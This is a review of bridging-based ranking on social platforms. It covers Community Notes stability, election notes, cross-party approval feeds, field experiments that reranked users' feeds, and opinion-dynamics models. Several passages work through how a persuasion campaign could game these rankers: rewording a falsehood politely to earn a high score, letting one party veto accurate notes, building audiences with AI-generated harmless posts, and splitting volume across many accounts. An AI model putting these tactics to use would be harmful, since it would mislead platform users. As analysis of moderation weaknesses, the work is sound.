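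Some notes disappear after publication because the algorithm recalculates their scores as new ratings come in. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that had appeared by June 2024 and found that 30.2% later lost their "helpful" status. Publication itself seems to cause some of these reversals. Many more people rated a note once it was visible. Those whose past ratings resembled the note author's became more supportive, and those whose ratings had differed became more hostile. Notes on health, politics and influential users' posts were the most likely to disappear. X now has a stabilisation period to gather more ratings for provisionally helpful notes, which may reduce these reversals.

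The published share also fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, according to Truong and colleagues. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) documents the same decline and warns that people may stop writing notes that nobody sees. Of contributors who wrote their first note in early 2023, 63% were still active six months later. By late 2024 this had dropped to 44%. Not getting published probably explains only part of the drop, because having a note published raises a first-time writer's chance of staying by just 5%, according to research in Mohammadi's review.

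### One claim, many posts

The calculation for notes A and B shows that bridging-based ranking can resist a large volume of ratings, but it doesn't protect against a large volume of posts. Each note belongs to one post, so when a persuasion campaign repeats a claim in different words, the new post starts without a note. Every reworded post needs its own note, and each note needs its own raters.

Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, measured how often posts on one platform repeat claims already corrected on another. They took 340 claims that had received a helpful note on X in one week of May 2026 and searched for them on Bluesky, a rival network. They found 140 of the claims there, in 916 posts. For 438 of those posts, nearly half, volunteers on X had already written a note and rated it helpful when the post went up, but Bluesky readers had no way of seeing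 it there.

X already copies notes between posts that contain the same image or video. Matching text is harder because software must judge whether a note written for one sentence fits another. Arora and colleagues built a tool that does this for Bluesky. It found 70.1% of the posts it should have, and 72.6% of the matches it made were right. More than a quarter of its labels would have put a correction on a post it didn't fit, which is too many for a system whose main asset is the trust of both sides. Still, reuse is the most promising answer to repeated claims because it takes up no more of raters' limited time.

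### Politics, and the Los Angeles rumour

A rule that requires agreement between opposing groups will publish the fewest notes on the topics where they disagree most. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same country over the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes that appeared | All notes that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
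| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Notes about scams, fraud and impersonation were published far more often, at 39%. Among posts with proposed notes, those from the most divisive accounts rarely received a published one. The share was about 3% for Elon Musk and below 0.1% for Kamala Harris's campaign. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that Community Notes under-moderates polarising content by design. Their figures alone don't prove this, because election notes may be worse on average than notes about scams, and raters would then be right to reject more of them. But Mohammadi and colleagues report that the Center for Countering Digital Hate examined accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election and found that 74% never reached users.

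A rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026 is a clear case because the facts were easy to check. Posts on X claimed that officials had added 24,000 votes to the count and that Spencer Pratt, the leading conservative, had received none of them. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, traced the claim to a delay in the Associated Press's automated results feed. On the night of 3 June, the feed updated the totals for one group of candidates sixty seconds before it updated the group that included Pratt. Somebody took a screenshot between the two updates, which together added 21,870 votes to Pratt's total, more than either of his main rivals gained. The county had published the records, and a federal prosecutor appointed by the Trump administration reviewed them and called the claim false.

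DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim, and the posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes were accurate and cited sources such as the county's results page. Eight argued that the rumour was true. By 10 June, none of the 60 had reached "helpful" status, so none of the posts carried a correction.

A lack of ratings can't explain this, because NoteTracker, a dashboard run by Toronto Metropolitan University, classed nearly all of these notes as deadlocked rather than short of ratings. DiResta argues that people who wanted to believe the election was rigged rated accurate notes as unhelpful, which gave one party a veto over a basic fact. This is an inference, because the data DiResta examined recorded each note's text and status but not how each person rated it. DiResta also mentions that a note's raters come mostly from the people who saw the post, who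 may not have been a varied group. With 25 million views and dozens of notes, though, a veto seems more likely.

In the worked example, one side can veto a note without being unanimous. If everyone at +1 rates an accurate note as 1, it appears only if the average rating at −1 is above 0.4. Six out of ten people at −1 can therefore keep it off the post by rating it 0, however strong its evidence and however many people at +1 support it. Requiring support from both sides blocks good notes as well as bad ones when only one side supports them.

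A persuasion campaign could exploit this without faking any ratings. No political party backs scams or miracle cures, and notes against them succeed fairly often. A false story that most of one party already wants to believe is much safer for the campaign, because real users will block the correction.

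## Ranking whole feeds by cross-party approval

Raters on Community Notes judge whether a correction is helpful, but a platform that ranked its whole feed by cross-party approval would apply the same test to jokes, recipes, war reports and campaign speeches. Political opponents can easily like the same recipe, but they rarely like the same article about abortion. The ranking could therefore change a feed's topics as well as its tone.

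### Seventy million Facebook links

Milli, Thorburn and colleagues looked for this effect among 70 million web links shared on Facebook (*Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*). The data, which Facebook released to researchers, record how many people saw and reacted to each link, and for US users they divide these counts by the politics of the pages those users follow (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, 2020, *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set*). Researchers can therefore rank links highly when people who would normally disagree value them.

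The earlier example of Greens and Blues used the simplest rule of this kind, which scores an item by its approval in the group that likes it less. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which reports on a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, calls this max-min agreement. The table applies the rule to four invented links.

| Link | Approval among Greens | Approval among Blues | Score |
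|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | 60% | 55% | 55 |
| Warning about a phone scam | 50% | 45% | 45 |
| Accurate report of an abortion ruling | 40% | 15% | 15 |
| Essay insulting opponents of abortion | 55% | 2% | 2 |

The rule correctly ranks the report above the insulting essay. But a reader who looks at only the top two links sees nothing about abortion.

Milli and colleagues found in the Facebook data that a simple version of bridging can raise the quality of the websites behind the top-ranked links, but can also push down links about controversial topics.

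The gain in quality is encouraging because ranking for something other than engagement doesn't always improve quality. The review *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that when Facebook gave some users a chronological feed in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70%. Facebook's usual ranking already considered quality to some extent. However, a website's quality is only a rough guide to whether any one of its articles is true.

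The Facebook data also come from a feed that the company was already adjusting. In *Beyond the share button*, Giglietto and Marino (2026) studied 130,448 widely shared links from the same source. For a given number of shares, links with strongly partisan audiences got fewer views and links from professional news organisations got more. These effects rose and fell as Facebook changed its rules, especially around the 2020 US election. Milli and colleagues therefore analysed reactions to links that Facebook had chosen to show. A bridging feed would show people other links, and publishers would start writing to suit it.

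The scarcity of published Community Notes on divisive topics suggests how large the loss could be. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that 27.2% of notes on scams and fraud were published, compared with 9.0% on COVID-19 and vaccines, 7.4% on elections and 6.3% on Israel and Gaza. Even if weaker notes explain part of the fourfold gap between scams and Gaza, a feed using a similar test would probably carry much less news about the war.

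### Ranking within topics

Milli and colleagues suggest making bridging "topic-aware" if a platform wants to preserve the range of subjects in its feed. One way is to compare each link only with others on the same subject. In the example, the two abortion links have an average score of 8.5, so the court report is 6.5 points above average for its topic. The other two links average 50, which puts the recipe 5 points above average. Ranking by these differences puts the court report first, the recipe second, the scam warning third and the insulting essay last.

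The "Diverse Approval" feed that Stray and colleagues tested in 2024 had a crude version of this safeguard, since it replaced political posts only with other political posts. This preserves the amount of politics in a feed, but political subjects that are easier to agree on can still displace the rest.

Topic-aware ranking requires somebody to define the topics. A report on crimes by immigrants could count as crime, immigration or race, and would compete against different posts in each. An operator could also word a post so that the software files it under a topic where most other posts score badly.

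Another approach is to guarantee groups of readers some representation on the page. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Revel, Milli and colleagues propose adding a "justified representation" constraint to the ranking of comments. Suppose 100 readers vote and the page has room for ten comments. Under the standard form of the constraint, if any ten readers all approve of the same comment, at least one of them must approve of something on the page. This would make a sizeable minority less likely to find nothing it supports. But the guarantee depends on the voters being real people. An operator with a tenth of the voting accounts could secure a place for its own message.

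### Is demotion censorship?

"Censors" is a strong word for ranking a link lower, since the link stays online and the rule applies equally to both parties.

A post's position in a feed strongly affects how much attention it gets. Chan and Saha (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people the same posts in different orders on an imitation of Reddit's popular page. Posts in lower positions got about 40% less engagement, although participants rarely mentioned rank as a reason for their choices. Position didn't change how trustworthy or relevant participants thought a post was. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a feed that recommends academic papers on Bluesky, also found that likes and reposts depended strongly on a post's position.

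A 40% loss falls well short of suppression, but a real platform chooses from far more posts than anyone will read, so a demoted post may end up where almost nobody scrolls. If this happened to nearly every post about a war, people would hear much less about the war, and few would know why. Although "demotes" is the fairer word for what happens to one link, "censors" comes closer to describing the effect on a whole subject. It wrongly suggests, however, that someone set out to silence the subject.

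### Agreement and accuracy

The Facebook analysis shows which links would rise, but it can't show how reading them would affect people's beliefs. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen tested this in a 2023 experiment with US residents, reported in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2024). A longer 2026 version of the paper has the same general conclusions.

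In the first stage, 497 people voted up, voted down or passed on 72 short arguments about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. In the second stage, 995 other people, half of them liberal, rated their belief about each topic from 0 to 100, read three of the arguments and then rated their belief again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five feeds. One feed showed arguments picked at random, and the other four showed arguments selected using the first group's votes.

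Besides bridging, they tested "intelligence-based" ranking, which tries to make a group's beliefs more accurate. They showed readers arguments that the other side liked and their own side tended to pass over, hoping to expose them to inconvenient facts.

The researchers compared feeds by repeatedly drawing groups of 100 people who had seen the same feed. They measured consensus by the change in the variance of a group's beliefs on the opinion topics, and accuracy by the change in the squared error of its average forecast. The table shows how often a group from the bridging or intelligence feed did better than a group from each alternative, averaged over three topics. A figure of 50% would mean no difference.

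| Alternative feed | Arguments it showed | Bridging gave more consensus | Intelligence gave more accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any three | 35% | 67% |
| Engagement | Most votes, up or down | 38% | 17% |
| Personalised engagement | Most upvotes from the reader's own side | 65% | 60% |
| Bridging | Most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes | – | 57% |
| Intelligence | Most upvotes from the other side and passes from the reader's own | 33% | – |

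Bridging produced more consensus than personalised engagement, the feed most like those on today's platforms, but less than every other alternative, including three arguments picked at random. The researchers call this "partial support" for bridging because they had decided in advance that beating any one alternative would count.

The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* quotes Burton as saying that the intelligence feed improved accuracy compared with "both random and engagement-based ranking". That is true of personalised engagement, but the ordinary engagement feed beat the intelligence feed in 83% of comparisons, even though participants found its posts the least civil. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) is more cautious, stressing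 that results varied greatly by topic.

The experiment is weak evidence against bridging in general, because its ranking rule rewarded balance rather than broad approval. The rule would rank an argument with five upvotes from each side above one with 150 from liberals and 120 from conservatives, whereas max-min agreement would rank the second higher. Only about 200 people saw each feed, so the groups of 100 overlapped heavily, and different participants might have produced noticeably different percentages. The researchers also didn't measure how people felt about the other party. Ovadya and Thorburn don't intend bridging to make everyone believe the same things, so a feed could fail this test and still improve relations between the two sides.

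The distinction between consensus and accuracy matters more for persuasion. Suppose that, before July 2023, half of a group put the chance of a record-hot July at 90% and the other half put it at 50%. The average is 70% and the variance is 400. July did set the record, so the correct answer was 100% and the average has a squared error of 30² = 900. If a feed moves everyone to 60%, the group agrees completely and the variance falls to zero, but the squared error rises to 40² = 1,600. If a different feed moves the two halves to 100% and 60%, the squared error falls to 20² = 400, but the group agrees no more than before because the variance is still 400.

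Readers' impressions of a feed can be a poor guide to its effects. Participants rated the personalised engagement feed the most insightful of the five, but it left them with the least consensus and the least accurate beliefs.

### Trials by platforms

Little is publicly known about Facebook's experience with bridging. Stray and colleagues, citing a leaked internal document, report that Meta used diverse approval to rank comments. According to an article published by Nieman Lab, Facebook and X have used the core logic of bridging, "albeit not in the main feed". Comments are easier to rank this way than whole feeds, because comments under one post usually concern the same subject and can't push other subjects out of the feed.

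X began a closer test in June 2025. According to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025), the company used early likes to select ordinary posts and asked a small group of Community Notes contributors to rate them. Contributors could say, for instance, whether a post was funny or helped to unify people on a polarising issue. X planned to use the answers to build an open-source algorithm that identifies posts liked by people with different perspectives. Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge, said the company's data showed "quite a lot of agreement, even on controversial issues".

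X said at the launch that the ratings would not affect a post's reach, though they might later help X highlight posts, according to Social Media Today. The pilot therefore tested the signal, and as launched, it couldn't show how a feed built on that signal would affect readers. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the commentator Mick reads the feed code X published in December 2026 as still scoring posts mainly by predicted reactions such as likes, replies and shares.

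In the closest trial on Bluesky, researchers compared an engagement-based feed with one they call "diversified extremity" around the 2024 US election. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. The engagement feed made users think their network was more hostile to the other party, but it didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. Neither feed ranked posts by cross-party approval. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, some of the team behind the challenge are now building GreenEarth, an open recommender system that would let Bluesky users create feeds ranked this way.

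### What a persuasion campaign could get through

Ranking by cross-party approval should make one common kind of campaign less effective, because a post written to enrage one party against the other will score badly with the party it attacks. It gives much less protection against falsehoods that neither party has a reason to dislike. In the first stage of Burton's experiment, the chance that people upvoted an argument was 57% if it matched what they already believed and 24% if it didn't. Votes like these mostly measure agreement, so combining them across parties shows a platform what both parties find agreeable.

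Suppose a campaign invents a story that banks will soon charge customers to withdraw cash, and half of each party approves of it. Its max-min score is 50. An accurate report that a Green minister took bribes might win approval from 70% of Blues and 12% of Greens, so it would score 12 and rank far below the false story. Ranking within topics would help the bribery report, which would compete with other political scandals, but it would not lower the bank story.

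A campaign could also start with harmless posts that appeal to both parties, such as nostalgic photographs and animal rescues, which an AI system can supply indefinitely. Since people on X kept following accounts they had found through its algorithm, an operator might build an audience this way and change the subject later. The new posts might rank badly in the main feed, but followers could still see them in a chronological one.

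One party can also lower the ranking of true news, much as it can block an accurate note. If a campaign persuades most Blues that an accurate report about polluted drinking water is Green propaganda, their approval of the report might drop from 50% to 15%. The report's score would then drop too, even if nobody came to believe the water was clean.

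## Field experiments that reordered people's real feeds

During the 2024 US election campaign, several research teams reranked volunteers' feeds on live platforms. They found small improvements in people's feelings about the other party. None of them tested whether people became harder to manipulate.

### Five alternative rankings

The largest of these experiments was the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Stray and colleagues ran on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Participants installed a browser extension. When they opened one of the sites, the extension collected the first batch of posts, usually about 50, and sent the text to the researchers' server, which changed the list and returned it half a second later. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five ranking algorithms, or "rankers", or to a control group. The control group's posts also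 went through the server but came back in their original order, so a slower feed can't explain the results.

The team chose two of the rankers itself, and both use features of the text. Uprank Bridging scores each post and comment for six qualities (reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity) and sorts them by the average. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also subtracts points for hostile or manipulative language:

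score = average of the six qualities − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

The persuasion score covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and language that treats people as outsiders. The toxicity score covers general toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. Both rankers moved posts by about 30% of the list's length on average, or 15 places in a list of 50, without adding or removing any.

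A panel of judges picked the other three rankers from a public competition. These rankers added new posts to the feed, so the experiment tested more than reordering.

For Diverse Approval, a language model predicted how much an average Republican and an average Democrat would approve of each post, on a scale of 1 to 5. The ranker replaced political and social posts with ones that scored at least 3 for both, favouring those where the lower of the two scores was high. This is the max-min rule applied to predicted approval instead of votes. The researchers did not systematically check the predictions against the views of real Republicans and Democrats.

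Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that a language model judged to contradict expectations about the two parties, such as a report that Texas was producing more solar energy than California. It also looked for posts in which a source that a person usually agreed with said something the person would disagree with, and the reverse.

Add News inserted posts from 95 news outlets that two rating organisations, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, considered reliable. It matched the posts to topics already in the person's feed and limited them to 15% of it. This ranker relied on the outlet's reputation, a different signal from approval or wording.

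Of the five, only Diverse Approval is bridging-based ranking in the strict sense. The others pursue the same goal by different means.

### A small fall in polarisation

Across all five rankers, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by roughly 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over four decades, so the change would reverse about two and a half years of growth.

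The thermometer result is less certain than the index result. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The index result passes that threshold, but the researchers' advance plan didn't specify exactly how they would combine the questions into an index.

The table shows the results for each ranker. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level, and a negative figure for user experience means people reported worse experiences.

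| Ranker | Affective polarisation (standard deviations) | User experience (standard deviations) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

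Only two of the five rankers significantly reduced polarisation on their own, and neither selects posts by cross-party approval. Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that ranking by predicted approval works. It also doesn't show that predicted approval works worse than adding news, because the differences between the rankers are well within the margin of error.

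The researchers also conclude that a platform can reduce polarisation without necessarily losing engagement. Across all rankers, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. People in the Diverse Approval group, however, spent about a sixth less time on X, and their likes, shares and other reactions there fell by about a quarter.

The overall figures for time also need some caution, because they are almost identical to those for the two text-based rankers alone. The reported increase on X is 0.32 minutes a day, but a simple average of the five rankers would be 0.13. The reported figure may therefore mostly reflect the two text-based rankers, which never added a post.

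People reported a slightly worse experience of the platforms in a survey that asked, for instance, whether they had made a meaningful connection or seen something they considered bad for the world. The decline was largest for Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which inserted posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's summary suggests that news about the other party may be unpleasant to read, even if it reduces hostility. The team also hadn't been able to refine the rankers with test users first.

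General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no significant overall effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about the other party's support for violence, or knowledge of the news.

### How reliable are the results?

More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, and 17,095 installed the extension. The researchers analysed the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. Only 3,739 answered the last survey, in January 2025. The estimates of attitude change depend on the roughly 5,000 people, about half of those analysed, who answered at least one survey after the first.

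Dropout rates were similar in every group, so attrition probably did not create a false difference between the rankers and the control. Attrition could still make the results less representative, because people who leave a research extension running for months may be unusually patient or care less about what appears in their feed.

The treatment was also shorter than the six-month study. The two text-based rankers started on 6 September. The other three started in early October on X and Reddit, and on 21 October on Facebook. By the last survey, the first two groups had seen altered feeds for about four months and the others for about three. Stray and colleagues say that users generally adjust to a new algorithm within about three months, so this may have been long enough for the novelty to wear off. The experiment can't show whether the effect would last after the rankers stopped.

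Participants saw little of the altered feeds in that time. The extension worked only on desktop computers, where they spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites combined. Their phone feeds were unchanged.

The number of outcomes is a more serious concern. The researchers registered ten primary outcomes in advance. If the rankers had no effect on any of them and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the 5% threshold by luck would be

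1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

A strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The decline in user experience would meet that threshold, but the reduction in polarisation would not, since its estimate and standard error imply a p-value of about 0.02. Such a correction is overly strict when outcomes are related, and reducing polarisation was the stated purpose of four of the five rankers. Still, the experiment's evidence that people enjoyed their feeds less is stronger than its evidence that they became less hostile.

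Stray and colleagues had also planned in advance to pool the results from the five rankers. Pooling makes a small effect easier to detect, but it estimates the average effect of five quite different algorithms, and a platform would have to pick one or design its own mixture. All five estimates for polarisation were negative, but the rankers shared one control group, so the estimates were not independent. A chance rise in polarisation in that group would have made all five rankers look effective.

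It is also unclear how far the result applies beyond X. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the rankers started, the estimated fall in polarisation shrank to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. The smaller sample explains part of the loss of significance. Even so, the experiment offers only weak evidence that the rankers would reduce polarisation among people who use just Facebook or Reddit.

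### Moving hostile posts up and down

A shorter experiment gives clearer evidence about hostile posts. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a similar browser extension to change the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week in the summer of 2024, after three days of normal use.

An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes how a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. They made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the experiment changed their feeds.

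One part of the experiment moved hostile posts so far down the feed that participants saw 91% fewer of them than a control group did, and afterwards these participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party (interval 0.2 to 4.1). The other part inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants in this part felt 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party (interval 0.2 to 4.8). The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans.

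Increasing and decreasing exposure to hostile posts moved people's feelings in opposite directions, so the result is hard to attribute to the extension itself or to participants guessing what the researchers wanted. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while they were reading, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Neither increasing nor decreasing exposure had a detectable effect on time spent, likes or reposts.

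Stray and colleagues' 1.5 degrees and the 2.1 degrees in this experiment measure different things, although Stray and colleagues compare them and suggest that the result may be replicable. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 degrees is the change in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties. If someone's rating of their own party falls from 80 to 79.25 and their rating of the other party rises from 20 to 20.75, the gap narrows by 1.5 degrees, but they feel only 0.75 degrees warmer towards the other party. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people cooled towards their own party by about as much as they warmed towards the other. The rankers' effect on warmth towards the other party was therefore probably well under half of the effect Piccardi and colleagues found.

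There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect. Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people who identified with a party and whose feeds were at least 5% political. They removed nearly all hostile posts from view during an election campaign and took their final measurement the day after the treatment ended. Both effects are small compared with the 5.4 degrees that Stray and colleagues cite as the average for one-off interventions such as a conversation or a video. The effects of those interventions tend to fade, however, whereas a platform can keep a ranking rule running for everyone.

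### Why the 2020 Meta studies found no effect

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested several changes to Facebook and Instagram. Some users got a chronological feed, while others saw no reshared posts, less content from like-minded sources, or no political advertisements. According to Stray and colleagues, none of these changes affected polarisation.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team thinks the most likely explanation is that the Meta studies tested different algorithms. This is plausible, because none of Meta's changes selected posts by how they talked about the other party. Showing less from like-minded sources might make room for insults from the other side. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly.

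Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation for the Meta results. In their experiment, switching X's algorithm on shifted political opinions, but switching it off had no comparable effect, which they attribute partly to the accounts people kept following. The Meta researchers switched the algorithm off for people who had already used it, so they could have found no effect even if it had changed those people's views earlier. This may explain the results for political opinions, but it is less convincing for affective polarisation, which didn't change in Gauthier's experiment when the algorithm was switched on or off. Piccardi and colleagues also warmed people's feelings towards the opposing party within a week, even though their participants had already been using X's algorithm.

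The study of the chronological feed may also have compared it with an unusual version of Facebook's normal feed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that the study didn't account for emergency changes Facebook made to its algorithm after the 2020 election to limit false claims of voter fraud. If those changes temporarily reduced misinformation in the normal feed, replacing that feed would have made less difference. The criticism concerns exposure to misinformation, though, and we can only guess whether the changes also hid an effect on polarisation.

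The results may also differ because Facebook in 2020 and X in 2024 had different users and rules. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, warn that later changes to a platform may invalidate earlier findings. That warning applies to the newer experiments too. The difference in what the researchers changed seems the strongest explanation, but testing it properly would mean running Meta's changes and the newer rankers on the same platform at the same time.

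In a Bluesky trial described by Northwestern University, researchers randomly gave 2,000 users a "diversified extremity" feed, an engagement-based feed or a chronological one for eight weeks. The diversified feed reduced toxic posts and those from "super-posters", a small number of people who post a great deal, and increased constructive discussion. Moral outrage and political content were about 37% higher in the engagement feed than in the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% higher afterwards. Users of the engagement feed also perceived more hostility in their network, but that is a belief about other people and could change without any change in their own feelings. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not apply to a more evenly divided platform.

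### Would a whole platform see larger effects?

Stray and colleagues expect their rankers to have a larger effect if a platform adopted them, partly because they couldn't change mobile feeds, where people do most of their reading. Covering phones would increase exposure to the rankers, but the experiment doesn't establish how much polarisation would fall as a result, because the effect may not grow in proportion to the number of reranked posts.

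They also expect the effect to spread through the network, because people who are less polarised should share fewer polarising posts with their followers. They cite related experiments in support, but their own design couldn't test for this spread, since participants were scattered among millions of people with ordinary feeds. The Bluesky experiment gives some reason for doubt, because its engagement feed changed what people saw but had no significant effect on how they behaved.

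Their third reason is that a new ranking rule would change what people write. Journalists and politicians who lose attention by being hostile might become more constructive. Stray and colleagues cite studies in which creators adjusted to algorithms, but nobody in their experiment had any reason to write for the new rankers. Changes in what people write could be the largest effect of adopting the rankers, and might not be good, because the operators of a persuasion campaign would adjust too.

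### What a campaign could do

None of these experiments included a campaign that tried to beat the ranking rule, and none measured how far such a campaign could move people's opinions. The closest outcome was the news knowledge test in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Participants saw five recent headlines, some of which the researchers had altered to make them false, and were asked which were true. One false headline said that a federal court had ruled that Google was not an illegal monopoly. The rankers made no detectable difference to scores, even for people who saw extra posts from reliable news outlets. The test mainly measured whether people had followed the news, so it is weak evidence of whether they would believe a well-written falsehood.

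The rankers' designs nevertheless suggest how a campaign might respond. What follows is inference, since nobody in these experiments tested it.

With the two text-based rankers, a campaign can keep its claim and change its tone. Suppose an operator wants to convince a town that its tap water is poisoned. An angry post accuses the council of killing children and calls its supporters traitors. It might score 0.1 for the six bridging qualities, 0.8 for persuasion and 0.6 for toxicity:

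0.1 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.6

A second post comes from an invented mother. She describes her daughter's illness, thanks the council's staff for their patience and asks whether any neighbours have noticed the same taste. It might score 0.7, 0.1 and 0:

0.7 − 0.05 − 0 = 0.65

The second post is just as false, but it contains a personal story, respect and curiosity, which are three of the six qualities the ranker rewards.

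Having to write politely would still hinder a campaign meant to make the parties hate each other. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, an average of about 11 extra hostile posts a day was enough to make people colder towards the other party. The researchers controlled the feed and could guarantee that those posts appeared, which an outside operator can't. A ranker that pushes hostile posts down would make it even harder for an operator to get them seen.

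The version of Diverse Approval that Stray and colleagues tested would have been harder to exploit, mainly because it took its replacement posts from a fixed list of sources, including news organisations, civil society groups, governors and members of Congress. The ranker would usually have replaced both a political falsehood from a new account, however friendly the wording, and a friend's post about a school closure. This protection is separate from cross-party approval and requires someone to decide in advance which sources to trust.

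The list also had gaps. Diverse Approval drew on sources collected by the Challenging Stereotypes team, including 95 Reddit communities, and a campaign can post in a community without controlling it. It could pose as a lifelong Republican who now supports abortion rights, or a Democrat who has turned against immigration. Challenging Stereotypes was designed to find surprising messages of this kind. The ranker filtered out outrage and conspiracy theories, but a calm personal account might pass.

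Ranking super-posters' posts lower, as in the Bluesky experiment, seems better suited to countering campaigns that depend on volume. It would limit an operator who publishes 3,000 posts a day from one account. But if the operator spreads the same posts across 1,000 accounts, each account publishes only three a day and looks like an ordinary user.

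## Adding connections between opposing groups

Besides reranking posts, a platform can change people's connections, for example by suggesting that a user follow someone from the other camp. In the earlier ring of six people, two such changes made the network less segregated but didn't change anyone's opinion. How opinions change afterwards depends on how people respond to contact with someone who disagrees. Most research on adding links assumes that contact brings opinions closer together, and calculates which links would help most.

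### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

Many of these calculations use a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person has an inner opinion, which never changes, and an expressed opinion, which also depends on the people around them. At each step, a person's expressed opinion becomes the average of their own inner opinion and their neighbours' current expressed opinions:

zᵢ = (sᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzⱼ) / (1 + Σ wᵢⱼ)

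Here sᵢ is person i's inner opinion and zᵢ is the opinion that person expresses. The weight wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between persons i and j. It is 0 if they have no link and, in the simplest version, 1 if they do. Both sums run over everyone else in the network. After enough steps the expressed opinions settle at

z = (I + L)⁻¹s

where s and z are lists of everybody's inner and expressed opinions. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. L, the graph Laplacian, describes the network: its diagonal entries are the total weight of each person's links, and the entry in row i and column j is −wᵢⱼ. The superscript −1 means the inverse of the matrix.

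The usual measure of polarisation in this research is the summed squared distance of expressed opinions from their average, z̄:

P = Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²

Dividing P by the number of people gives the variance.

Suppose four people have inner opinions of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Person 1 has a link to person 2, and person 3 has a link to person 4. Everyone hears only agreement, so they all express their inner opinions and P is 4. The platform then links person 2 to person 3. At the first step, person 2 averages an inner opinion of 1, person 1's opinion of 1 and person 3's opinion of −1, and moves to 1/3. Person 1 has no contact with the other side but now hears a milder person 2, and moves to 2/3 at the second step. The four opinions eventually settle at 5/7, 3/7, −3/7 and −5/7, so

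P = 2 × (5/7)² + 2 × (3/7)² = 68/49 = 1.39

A single link removes about 65% of the polarisation. Also linking person 1 to person 4 brings everyone to 1/3 or −1/3 and lowers P to 0.44.

The average opinion stays at 0 because new links in this model never change the average expressed opinion, which always equals the average inner opinion. If a campaign had already moved the average inner opinion towards a falsehood, connecting the camps would only cluster expressed opinions more tightly around that new average.

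### Why platforms might avoid these links

The new link also has a cost, because persons 2 and 3 now have a neighbour they disagree with. Researchers measure this by disagreement, the squared difference between the opinions at either end of each link, added up over all links:

D = Σ wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)²

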